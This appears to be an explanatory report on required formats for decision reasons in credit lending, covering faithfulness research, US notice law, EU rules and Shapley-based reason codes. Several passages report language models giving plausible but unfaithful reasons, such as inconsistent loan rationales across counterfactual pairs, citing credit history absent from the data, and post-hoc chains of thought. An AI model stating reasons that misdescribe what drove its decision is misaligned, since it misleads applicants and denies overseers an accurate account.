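# Required Explanation Formats and the Faithfulness of AI-Stated Reasons

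## What does it mean to require a format for reasons, and when is a stated reason faithful?

Banks, public agencies and software companies use computer models to make or prepare decisions about people, and they often have to explain those decisions. They seldom give their reasons in free form. US mortgage lenders report the reasons for each denial with codes from a standard list of nine. A school that grades essays with a language model (a system that produces text, such as ChatGPT) may have the model fill in a marking rubric before it gives a grade. A required format is any rule about the form reasons must take, such as a fixed list to choose from, a template, a rubric, or a limit on their number or length. Formats make reasons easier to compare and to process by machine. It is harder to tell whether they also cause the stated reasons to differ from the factors that drove the decision.

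### One denial in three forms

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) trained a model on loan records from 1970s Germany to predict which applicants were bad risks. They then had a language model turn the result for one denied applicant into a letter. The model put this person's credit risk at 70%. The length of the loan counted most. The applicant wanted 48 months, while approved applicants averaged about 18. The second most important factor was a checking account balance between 0 and 200 Deutsche Mark. The applicant's credit history had worked in their favour.

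Now suppose the lender may send only two codes and must take them from the mortgage list: debt-to-income ratio, employment history, credit history, collateral, insufficient cash, unverifiable information, incomplete application, mortgage insurance denied, and other. The thin checking account fits "insufficient cash" fairly well. The length of the loan, which weighed most, fits no specific code, so it has to go under "other". A clerk in a hurry might instead put "credit history", which sounds plausible for a loan denial but is the opposite of the truth in this case.

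A completed rubric might instead give the repayment period 0 out of 2 points, ready money 1 out of 2, and credit history 2 out of 2. The total of 3 is below the pass mark of 4, so the decision would be to deny. The codes and the rubric are illustrations, and only the letter comes from the study. Even the letter is more constrained than it looks, because the researchers' prompt gave the language model three factors to write about and rules on content and style.

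A closed list fixes which reasons the model can give, and each entry is a reason code. A template fixes the layout but not the content. A rubric or checklist fixes the questions, which the model usually has to answer before it decides. A limit restricts only how much the model may say. Real systems combine these formats. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) had four small language models judge mortgage applications in a two-line template, with the decision first and the reasons second, and permitted only the nine codes as reasons. The study set no limit on the number of codes but instructed the models to select only those that mattered to the decision. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, still averaged between 4.5 and 6 codes per denial, which is at least half the list.

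### Faithful, plausible, correct, fair

A stated reason is faithful to the degree that it matches what drove the system's decision. The standard definition of faithfulness, from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), is how accurately an explanation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model". The paper distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Its example of the danger of confusing the two is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the accompanying explanation persuasive, and assumes it gives the model's real grounds.

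Readers can't tell whether a stated reason is faithful just by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg show why with a thought experiment. Imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would perform better with the highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights go with right answers. But the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. So neither a reader's approval nor their improved performance is evidence of faithfulness.

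*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) reports a real case of a plausible reason that was not faithful. The test used a counterfactual pair, which is two inputs that differ in one factor. Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, judged two versions of a loan application that differed by one sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one and approved the other. The debt-to-income ratio was identical in both, but the model described it as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and said in the approval that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it. Each explanation looks fine when read alone. Across 2,500 applications, membership of a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points.

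A reason can be faithful even when the decision is wrong. The German credit model got about a quarter of its test cases wrong. If the loan's length led it to reject someone who would have repaid, "loan too long" is still a faithful reason. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want tests of faithfulness to ignore the right answers, which show only what the model should have done.

Fairness is also distinct from faithfulness. A lender who writes "we turned you down because of your neighbourhood" may be giving a faithful reason for an unfair decision. Decisions that look fair can also come with unequal reasons. Agarwal and colleagues built 8,373 pairs of applications with the same applicant and finances, placing one version in a neighbourhood with a large minority population and the other in a mostly White neighbourhood. Mistral-7B denied both versions at almost the same rate, so an audit of its decisions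 would find little. But among applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York that it denied in both versions, the original received an average of 3.47 reason codes and the White-neighbourhood version 2.56. The code "other", which gives an applicant nothing to fix or dispute, appeared in 51.3% of the original versions and 7.7% of the White-neighbourhood ones.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees, since an explanation loses something when it simplifies the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for judging it on a graded scale instead of as a yes or no. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, raise the problem that a list of factors can be read as making different claims, which is especially serious for short lists. "Late payments, recent credit inquiries" could mean that these two factors were enough for a denial,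 or that the denial depended on them, and one reading can be true while the other is false.

Researchers use working rules to judge whether an explanation is faithful. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) requires an explanation to mention a factor if and only if that factor changed the decision. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) prefer a looser rule in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, that a faithful explanation should help an outsider predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a model changes its diagnosis of heart disease when only the patient's age changes, an explanation that leaves out age fails both rules.

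### What produces the reasons

In a traditional scorecard, the applicant earns points on each item, and the lender uses those points to compute both the decision and the reasons for it, so anyone with the points can check them. Shanklin and colleagues describe an example method from US regulators, in which the lender picks the items on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed. The reasons can still depend on the lender's choice of reference profile, which is the real or constructed applicant with whom the lender compares the denied one.

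An opaque model needs a separate method to explain it. The German credit model was a random forest, which pools the predictions of many decision trees, and nobody can read reasons directly from it. Van den Bulck and colleagues used SHAP, a widely used method that gives each input an attribution, a number for how much that input pushed this applicant's score up or down, averaged over the possible combinations of inputs. A language model then put the top three attributions into prose. The resulting explanation can be wrong because SHAP misdescribes the forest or because the prose misdescribes SHAP's output. In the team's tests, certain values in the applicant's record led language models to add plausible but false statements.

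A language model can also make the decision and write its own reasons, as all four of Agarwal's models did. This is the least clear arrangement. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that such a model has no access to the process behind its output and produces the explanation the way it produces any other text. That seems too strong. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models and found that each model's explanations helped other language models predict its behaviour. They helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones, which is hard to explain if the models have no self-knowledge at all. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer.

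Many language models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. When a model can't solve a problem without working through it, the written steps may be how it reaches the answer. In other cases the text is a post-hoc rationalization, a justification made to fit a decision that the model reached on other grounds, so a chain of thought isn't always a transcript of the decision.

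Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked at the internal activity of five small models just before the first word of reasoning, and could usually predict the final answer from it. Most of their prediction scores were above 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The main exception was logic puzzles, at 0.69 to 0.88, which suggested to the researchers that the models work out those answers while they write. When the researchers pushed the internal signal towards the wrong answer, the models sometimes invented facts to support it; one wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. An early answer doesn't by itself make the later reasons unfaithful, since a model could settle on the answer early for the same reasons it later gives. The models were also tiny by current standards, so the scores may not carry over to larger ones.

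### How a form could do harm

The simplest harm is leaving a factor that drove the decision out of the stated reasons. Shanklin and colleagues work through a case based on a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure gives each factor in the pair 2 of the 4 points, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either factor in the pair would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the applicant has no reason to check it. The even split partly causes the omission, but a notice with room for four reasons would have listed all four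 factors.

Leaving out a reason can hurt applicants even when every stated reason is true. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for US public housing with assets above the limit and a home of its own, either of which bars admission. A language model, told to explain the denial in two to four sentences, cited only the assets. If the family spends down its savings and reapplies, it will be denied again because it still owns a home.

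Substitution, in which a reason that did not drive the decision replaces one that did, is worse. A closed list makes this easy because it supplies plausible reasons to choose from. The applications in Agarwal's study contained no credit information. A Llama model tuned for finance nonetheless gave "credit history" as a reason in 52.6% of the denials it issued for Black neighbourhoods in Georgia, and in 45.9% when the same applications came with data from a White neighbourhood. The model may have guessed the applicants' credit from where they lived, in which case the neighbourhood was the actual reason and the stated reason obscured this. The study can't show that the list caused the substitution, because none of its models gave reasons in free prose, where models also make things up.

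Requiring a model to fill in a form before it decides can also change the decision. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of getting a yes-or-no prediction from a model: reading the probability of "yes" directly, or letting the model write a rationale and then answer. In four domains, the direct reading ranked real outcomes more accurately. The gap reached 13.7 points in models whose training examples included rationales, while in a model without special training the rationale helped slightly, by 2.2 points. When a form does change the decision, the stated reasons could still be perfectly faithful to the decision the model made, even though it would have decided differently without the form.

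A rubric that agrees with the verdict doesn't prove that the verdict came from the rubric. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking the Chain* that a model can go straight from the input to its verdict and still produce a matching rubric. They test for this by editing the rubric and checking whether the verdict changes.

### The case for forms

The reverse is just as plausible, because a form can require a writer to address an awkward point that free prose would let them skip. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, gave three language models quiz questions with several candidate answers, each with a short profile. Without being asked, the models stated what was missing from a rejected candidate's profile in 20.8% of cases. When asked directly, they did so in 72.5%, and their answers were no less accurate. However, about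 32% of the specific complaints were plainly false, because the profile contained what the model had listed as missing. That share was about the same whether or not the models were asked, so asking produced more true reasons and more false ones.

Arunkumar V found a clearer benefit from asking for every rule that caused a denial instead of the default short summary. This improved the explanations of every openly available model that had room to improve. Both requests called for more reasons and left the wording open, so their results provide little support for requiring two codes from a list of nine. Herrewijnen and colleagues, however, recommend fixed output structures, together with a verification step, as a safeguard when a language model puts another method's findings into words.

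Leaving the wording open does not guarantee faithfulness either. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked models to edit a text just enough to reverse their own verdict on it. When the models first had to pick out the key evidence, their edits were smaller and closer to what human annotators had marked as important, but reversed the verdict less often. The researchers concluded that the tidier explanations reflected "the structure imposed by the prompt".

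## What do the rules on credit and automated decisions require a notice to say?

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires US lenders to give applicants specific reasons for adverse action, which includes denying an application, closing an account, worsening its terms and refusing to raise a credit limit. Congress passed the act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it added the duty to give reasons and extended the ban to race, religion, age and other grounds.

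The Federal Reserve Board (2011), which wrote the rules until that year, said a lender can comply either by sending the reasons with every refusal or by telling refused applicants that they have a right to the reasons. Applicants who don't receive the reasons with the refusal have 60 days to ask for them, and the lender then has 30 days to answer.

### What the notice is for

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal regulator that took over the rules in 2011. Its circular on complex algorithms, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), draws on court rulings and a 1976 Senate report to explain why lenders must give reasons for a refusal. According to the circular, lenders who know they must explain a refusal are less likely to discriminate. Applicants who learn why a lender refused them can improve their finances, or point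 out that the lender relied on wrong or incomplete information. Congress also expected the notices to help competition in the credit market.

Some of these purposes need more faithful reasons than others. A vague reason such as "credit history" might still push someone to pay bills on time, which would probably help with the next application. But to correct an error, the applicant has to know which piece of information to check. The duty also does little to discourage discrimination if a lender can safely pick a harmless-sounding reason from a list.

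### The actual reasons, but not how they counted

Regulation B, the CFPB's rule for applying the act, requires the reasons to be specific and to be the principal reasons for the decision. A lender can't just write that the applicant missed the passing score or didn't meet its internal standards.

The CFPB's official comments on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, contain most of the detail. They require the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which is close to Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness. If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must come only from factors that the system scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

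A lender must also give the actual reason for its decision, even if the applicant can't see what that reason has to do with repaying a loan. The CFPB gives "age of automobile" as an example.

A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. It can list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. Someone who reads "age of automobile" may therefore not know whether the car was too old or too new.

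Regulation B does not specify how many reasons a notice must give. The CFPB comments only that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Since a lender may not leave out a principal reason, an applicant with five should presumably get all five. But the comments don't say how much a factor must weigh to be "principal", so a lender could stop at four by deciding that the fifth is not principal.

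For scoring systems, the comments accept two ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant with the average of people who only just passed, as in the earlier scorecard example, or with the average of all applicants. The comments also accept any other method that gives substantially similar results. The two averages can differ, so two lenders with the same scorecard could lawfully send the same applicant different reasons, even though the law requires each to give the actual reasons.

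When a lender combines a score with a loan officer's review, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the score falls in a grey area and the officer refuses the loan, the lender must give reasons from both stages. If a single fact such as a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

Regulation B is less clear about a language model that reads the whole application. It treats credit systems that don't meet its statistical standards for scoring as "judgmental", and the reasons given for a judgmental decision must relate to what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed. If a language model makes the decision, there may be no such person.

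### A checklist that lenders may not simply tick

The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains the regulation's sample notices. The best known part is the checklist on form C-1, which lists 23 reasons, from "length of employment" to "bankruptcy", and ends with a line for "Other, specify". Lenders may design their own forms, but they have a strong incentive to use the sample notices, because using them properly satisfies the duty to give reasons.

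Under the form's instructions, ticking the closest listed reason does not satisfy the law if the listed reasons aren't the factors the lender used. The lender must add the real factor to the form, or tick "other" and explain. For example, the CFPB says that a lender that considers references from banks but ignores those from finance companies should write "insufficient bank references" instead of ticking the form's "insufficient credit references". A lender that often relies on an unlisted reason should change the list.

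Form C-1 would not fit the German applicant well either, since none of its 23 entries mentions the length of a loan or the balance of an account. The lender would have to write in both of these reasons. Ticking "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would break the rule, even though it sounds plausible.

Even a reason on the list can be prohibited. If a lender had enough information to decide and refused the loan on other grounds, the CFPB does not allow it to give "Credit application incomplete", the first reason on the form, even if some of the paperwork was missing.

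The checklist is not legally exhaustive, but a busy office could easily treat it as if it were, because ticking a box is quicker than writing an explanation and a familiar reason probably draws fewer complaints than an unusual one.

### The two circulars on AI, and their withdrawal

In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB concluded that lenders may not use a model for credit decisions if it is so complex that they can't identify the reasons for a denial. Lenders can't use their failure to understand their own methods as a defence.

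In a footnote, the CFPB addressed methods that explain a model after the fact, which include SHAP, the attribution method in the German example. It wrote that such explanations only approximate the model and that lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible with less interpretable models.

In its next circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), first released in September 2023, the CFPB repeated that a lender may not tick the closest reason on the checklist when the real one is missing. It then applied the rule to newer kinds of data. If an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be good enough, even if the lender believed that the profession mattered because of future earnings. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing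 history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods.

These examples show that a reason must be specific as well as accurate. "Purchasing history" would be true, but the CFPB objected that a broad reason can hide the specific one. It also pointed out that lenders don't have to explain why a factor counted, so a precise name for the factor may be the only explanation an applicant gets.

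Neither circular is in force. The CFPB, under new leadership, withdrew both on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It gave three reasons, none specific to credit notices: it now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies; it had less need for guidance because it was cutting back its own enforcement; and it saw no strong case that anyone had relied on documents that were generally non-binding. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recorded in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025) that the CFPB had neither analysed costs and benefits nor asked for public comments.

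The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2025), an advocacy group, argued that the withdrawal left the statute, the regulation and the official comments unchanged, and that courts can still find the withdrawn reasoning persuasive. It was writing for lawyers who represent consumers, so it had an interest in that conclusion. The texts support the first claim, since the ban on ticking the closest reason is in Appendix C and "age of automobile" is in the official comments.

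Lenders and applicants no longer have the CFPB's explanation of how those rules apply to AI. A lender could now argue that "insufficient projected income" accurately describes a factor based on profession, and a court would have to decide without current guidance. The agency also said it would not prioritise action against companies that departed from the withdrawn documents, though state attorneys general and other federal regulators can enforce the law too.

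A larger change to Regulation B in 2026 again left the notice requirements in section 1002.9 and the sample forms as they were. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking policy could be unlawful because it disadvantaged one group more than others. The change took effect on July 21, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026).

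The notice may matter more under the CFPB's new reading of the act. Under that reading, a neutral factor that stands in for race or sex violates the act only if the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage people on that ground. Intent is hard to prove, and a notice that gave a false reason could be useful evidence of it.

Bank supervisors are still concerned about such factors. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

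### Reasons for a score, and codes for the government

A denied applicant may receive a second list of reasons in the same mailing, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). A lender that relies on a credit score from a consumer report must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it. The act defines key factors as all the relevant reasons, in order of importance, but generally limits the list to four. It allows a fifth if the number of recent credit inquiries was a key factor.

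These factors explain the score rather than the decision. A lender might refuse someone with a good score because their income is too low for the loan, and the key factors would then be true but unrelated to the refusal. The CFPB therefore does not accept the key factors as a substitute for the lender's own reasons. Form C-1 has room for both lists, and an applicant could easily read them as one.

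The FCRA's requirements also depend on the source of a record. PYMNTS gives the example of a lender checking an applicant's rental history. If the record came from a consumer reporting agency, the lender must name the agency. If it came from another outside source, such as a landlord, the applicant gets 60 days to ask in writing about the nature of the information. In both cases, a lender that refused the loan mainly because of the rental history must still give that as a reason under ECOA.

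The nine denial codes from the earlier example belong to a different system. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), mortgage lenders report application data to the government, which publishes much of it so that people can compare lenders and look for discrimination. A lender can report up to four codes for each denial. If it chooses "other", it must describe the reason in a text field, but the public data omits this description.

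Codes suit that purpose because nobody could easily compare millions of free-form explanations, but they are much less specific than the notice. "No credit file", "bankruptcy" and "number of recent inquiries" are separate entries on form C-1, and all three would naturally be coded as "credit history" in the HMDA data. A lender can therefore send a precise notice and file a vague report without doing anything wrong.

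A lender that writes the notice from the reporting code may not give a specific enough reason. "Credit history" alone would probably be too broad for Regulation B, and "other" alone certainly would be. Experiments that make language models choose from the nine codes, such as the one by Agarwal and colleagues, therefore test the reporting format, not the notice. A lender that had a model write its notices would have to ask it for more specific reasons.

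Lenders' duty to report denial reasons can also change separately from their duty to give them to applicants. In May 2026 the CFPB dropped denial reasons from the data that lenders must collect and report on small-business loans, according to its summary of the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*. Business applicants still have their own rights to notice and reasons under section 1002.9.

### Rules that prescribe less

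European law has no equivalent of form C-1, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment found that she couldn't afford it. She wanted to know how the assessor, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had reached that result.

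The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so a formula or a description of every computing step would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

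A US lender must name the factor but need not explain how it counted. The European court was open to an answer about how the result would change if the applicant's data were different, which is often what an applicant most wants to know. Someone with access to the system can test such an answer by changing the data and running the assessment again. But the GDPR right applies only if the person asks, and there is no standard set of reasons that would let a regulator compare thousands of answers.

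Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to have an organisation explain a decision it based on the output of an AI system. The right covers many high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The act does not require a list, a set number of reasons or a particular layout.

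Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, which for credit scoring would mean a delay until December 2027 at the latest. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those requirements but relies on the same classification of systems as high-risk, so people could dispute whether delaying the requirements also delays Article 86.

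Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, comes closer to the US credit rules. A company that used a high-risk system to refuse someone a loan, a job or a home would have had to state the principal reason or reasons, how much and in what way the system contributed, and the types and sources of data it used. The state has since amended the law, and the amended version takes effect in January 2027. The 2024 text is still a useful comparison because it included the credit rules' idea of principal reasons but no checklist.

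A company that sends thousands of refusals will probably write its own template under any of these laws. Applicants would still get reasons in a set form, but the company would have chosen the form, and its staff would have no official instructions against ticking the closest listed reason when the actual one is missing.

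## How does a scoring model's output become a short list of reasons?

A credit model usually produces one number, such as a 29% chance that the applicant will default. A failing score doesn't count as a reason, so the lender has to identify the factors behind the number. The steps are to choose a reference profile, compute how much each factor contributed to the difference between the applicant's score and that profile's, combine related factors, rank them, keep the top few, and attach a standard phrase to each. Software carries out most of these steps, but people decide in advance how it handles each one, and changing almost any of those decisions can change the reasons the applicant reads.

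### Scorecards and the two official methods

On a scorecard, every factor has its own points, and the score is their sum:

$$S(x) = s_1(x_1) + s_2(x_2) + \dots + s_K(x_K)$$

Here $x_j$ is the applicant's value for factor $j$, such as four years of credit history, and $s_j(x_j)$ is the number of points for that value. To find the reasons for a denial, the lender computes a gap for each factor:

$$g_j = \bar{s}_j - s_j(x_j)$$

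In this formula, $\bar{s}_j$ is the average number of points that a reference group earned on the factor. The factors with the largest gaps become the reasons. Both methods in the CFPB's official comments work this way, but the reference group is applicants who only just passed in one and all applicants in the other.

The choice of group can change the answer. Take an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 60 and an applicant who scores 45.

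| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 24 | 4 | 32 | 12 |
| Card use | 10 | 22 | 12 | 19 | 9 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 15 | 0 | 25 | 10 |
| Total | 45 | 61 | 16 | 76 | 31 |

If the notice has room for two reasons, comparing the applicant with people who just passed makes those reasons card use and payment history, while a comparison with all applicants makes them payment history and length of credit history. The applicant's short credit history doesn't stand out in the first comparison because people who just passed this scorecard also tended to have short histories.

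The gaps always add up to the difference between the group's average total and the applicant's. In the comparison with people who just passed, that difference is 16 points, very close to the 15 points by which the applicant fell short of passing. In the comparison with all applicants it is 31, so about half of it is points the applicant didn't need to pass. If a lender is so strict that the average applicant fails, it will deny some people with above-average scores, and comparing them with all applicants may reveal hardly any shortfalls to report.

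The two methods can disagree about the top reason, so requiring any other method to give substantially similar results isn't demanding. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) adds that it isn't clear whether lenders use either of the two.

### Models in which factors have no points of their own

In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on another. Heavy card use might count for a lot in a two-year-old credit file and for little in a fifteen-year-old file with no missed payments. Card use then has no fixed number of points, so the lender can't compute a gap for it.

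The Wells Fargo procedure from the earlier example of a two-reason notice is meant for such models. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, start by converting the predicted probability of default, $p$, into log-odds:

$$f(x) = \ln\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}$$

Log-odds are zero when the probability is 50%, negative below that and positive above it. The lender picks an approved reference profile, $x^A$, to compare with the denied applicant, $x^D$. The procedure then divides the difference in log-odds among the factors:

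$$f(x^D) - f(x^A) = E_1 + E_2 + \dots + E_K$$

If the model has only two factors, the contribution of factor 1 is

$$E_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\{\big[f(x_1^D, x_2^D) - f(x_1^A, x_2^D)\big] + \big[f(x_1^D, x_2^A) - f(x_1^A, x_2^A)\big]\Big\}$$

The software switches factor 1 from the reference's value to the applicant's and records how much the log-odds change. It does this twice, once with factor 2 at the applicant's value and once with factor 2 at the reference's value, and averages the two changes.

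For $K$ factors, the formula is

$$E_k = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\Big[f(x_k^D, x_S^D, x_{\text{rest}}^A) - f(x_k^A, x_S^D, x_{\text{rest}}^A)\Big]$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ of the other factors, including the empty set. Factors in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference's. The bracket measures how much the log-odds change when factor $k$ also switches from the reference's value to the applicant's. If the factors switch one at a time in a random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the factors in $S$ switch before $k$. Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in 1953 to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players, and SHAP, the method in the German example, also uses it. SHAP averages over many values for the factors that haven't switched, whereas Nair and colleagues take those values from a single reference profile. Their version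 therefore only needs the model's output for each mixture of the two profiles, which means 1,024 outputs for ten factors and about a million for twenty. They consider this manageable.

On an ordinary scorecard, the Shapley method gives the same answer as the official methods. Each factor's contribution is the difference in points on that factor, and averaging that difference over everyone who just passed reproduces the gaps in the table. In a model where factors interact, no factor has its own points for the official methods to compare, so it is hard to say what a "substantially similar" result would be.

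### Whom to compare the applicant with

Nair and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers. Their model was a neural network with ten factors, and they denied anyone whose predicted chance of default was above 25%. Their reference profile used the 75th percentile of each factor and had a 1.6% chance of default.

One denied applicant had a predicted chance of 29.4%, with log-odds 3.24 higher than the reference's. Length of credit history accounted for 59.5% of the difference, and credit inquiries in the past year accounted for 31.2%.

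But the applicant had come close to approval. The cutoff, a 25% chance of default, corresponds to log-odds of −1.10, and the applicant's were −0.88, only 0.22 above it. The procedure explained the difference between the applicant and a very safe customer, and more than nine-tenths of that difference lay below the cutoff, where applicants are approved. The inquiries contributed 1.01, so without them the lender would probably have approved this person, even with the same credit history.

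Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the approval line, in the part of the approved region closest to the denied applicant. A notice is supposed to explain why the lender denied the application instead of approving it, and one of the two official methods already uses people who just passed as its reference. Congress also wanted notices to teach applicants where they fell short, and comparing them with what they needed to qualify does that better than comparing them with a customer far above the standard.

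The Wells Fargo procedure works with any reference, including the approved profile nearest to the applicant. Nair and colleagues describe that choice as the most favourable for the applicant, but they caution that the approval line is itself estimated from data and that a lender might struggle to explain to its customers why it compared each of them with a different profile.

A lender that compares an applicant with people who narrowly passed must still choose which of those people to use. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) simulates an applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on a debt and was using 53% of their revolving credit, which is mostly credit cards. Compared with a broad sample of people who narrowly passed, the late debt contributed most. Compared with people who passed despite payment problems more like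 the applicant's, and who used 27% of their revolving credit on average, revolving credit use contributed most. Both results are faithful to the same model, but a notice with four phrases on it doesn't show which comparison group the lender used.

Barocas and colleagues offer a partial defence of more distant comparisons. The official methods identify an applicant's worst deficiencies rather than the easiest route to approval. An applicant told only the easiest fix may never learn that another factor greatly lowered their score, which would be especially serious if they couldn't change that factor, such as race. This is a good reason to report factors with large contributions as well as fixable ones. It is a weaker reason to measure those contributions against an exceptionally safe customer, because that comparison makes some factors look large even though the applicant could have passed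 without improving them.

### How grouping changes the reasons

Credit models often contain several measures of much the same thing. Nair and colleagues' model had three measures of late payment and two of credit inquiries. This overlap affected the short list of reasons for a second denied applicant, who had an 85.8% predicted chance of default.

| Ranked singly | Share of difference | Ranked in groups | Share of difference |
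|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts 30 days late, past year | 31.3% | Late payments | 75.7% |
| Amount now past due | 28.9% | Length of credit history | 30.2% |
| Length of credit history | 26.5% | Card and loan use | −0.3% |
| Accounts 60 days late, past six months | 16.6% | Balances | −5.5% |

The leading shares add up to more than 100% because some factors, mainly the balances, counted in the applicant's favour. Without grouping, three of the four reasons on a notice would be about late payments. Grouping combines those three into one, which leaves room for other reasons.

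Grouping also avoids a technical problem. The Shapley formula requires the model's output for mixtures of two people's records, and some mixtures are impossible. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of card balance, credit limit and utilization, which is the balance divided by the limit. If the software takes the balance from one person and the utilization from another, the model scores a record that nobody could have. Switching all three together prevents this.

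A group's contribution can differ from the sum of its factors' separate contributions. The three late-payment measures contributed a total of 4.546 when treated separately and 4.476 as a group. Grouping also raised the contribution of credit history from 1.565 to 1.785, although it was a single factor in both versions. The lender therefore has to choose its groups before it computes the contributions.

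An invented example shows how much can depend on that decision. Suppose six factors explain why an applicant fell 49 points short of the reference profile, and that the points simply add up:

| Factor | Contribution to the shortfall |
|---|---|
| Card use | 12 |
| Inquiries | 9 |
| Missed payments | 8 |
| Overdrafts | 7 |
| Gambling spending | 7 |
| Cash advances | 6 |

A notice with three reasons would list card use, inquiries and missed payments, which cover 29 of the 49 points. It would not mention the overdrafts, the gambling or the cash advances. If the lender grouped these as "account behavior", their combined 20 points would make that the top reason. The notice would then list account behavior, card use and inquiries, which cover 41 points.

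The lender could also have grouped cash advances with card use, since people usually take cash advances on a credit card. That group would contribute 18 points, the top three reasons would cover 35 points, and the notice would no longer mention overdrafts or gambling. Both groupings are sensible, and a lender that would rather not discuss gambling could choose this one without stating anything false.

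Suppose the lender uses the first grouping, but its list of reason codes has no entry for account behavior. Under the rules, the lender should write the reason in. If its software can only choose from the list, it will probably skip account behavior, the largest cause in the calculation, and move to the next group that has a code. The notice will then list card use, inquiries and missed payments, the same three reasons as before the grouping.

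Adding the code solves only part of the problem. "Account behavior" covers 20 points, but an applicant probably wouldn't guess that it includes gambling. The CFPB raised the same objection to "purchasing history" in its withdrawn circular. Broad groups let a short list cover more of the decision, but they tell the applicant less about each part.

### When factors count only together

In the earlier example by Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy card use add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only together. The Shapley formula splits this joint effect evenly, which keeps both factors off the two-reason notice. To get there, it switches the short history on twice. With heavy card use already present, the log-odds rise by 4, and without it they don't change:

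$$E_{\text{history}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(4 + 0) = 2$$

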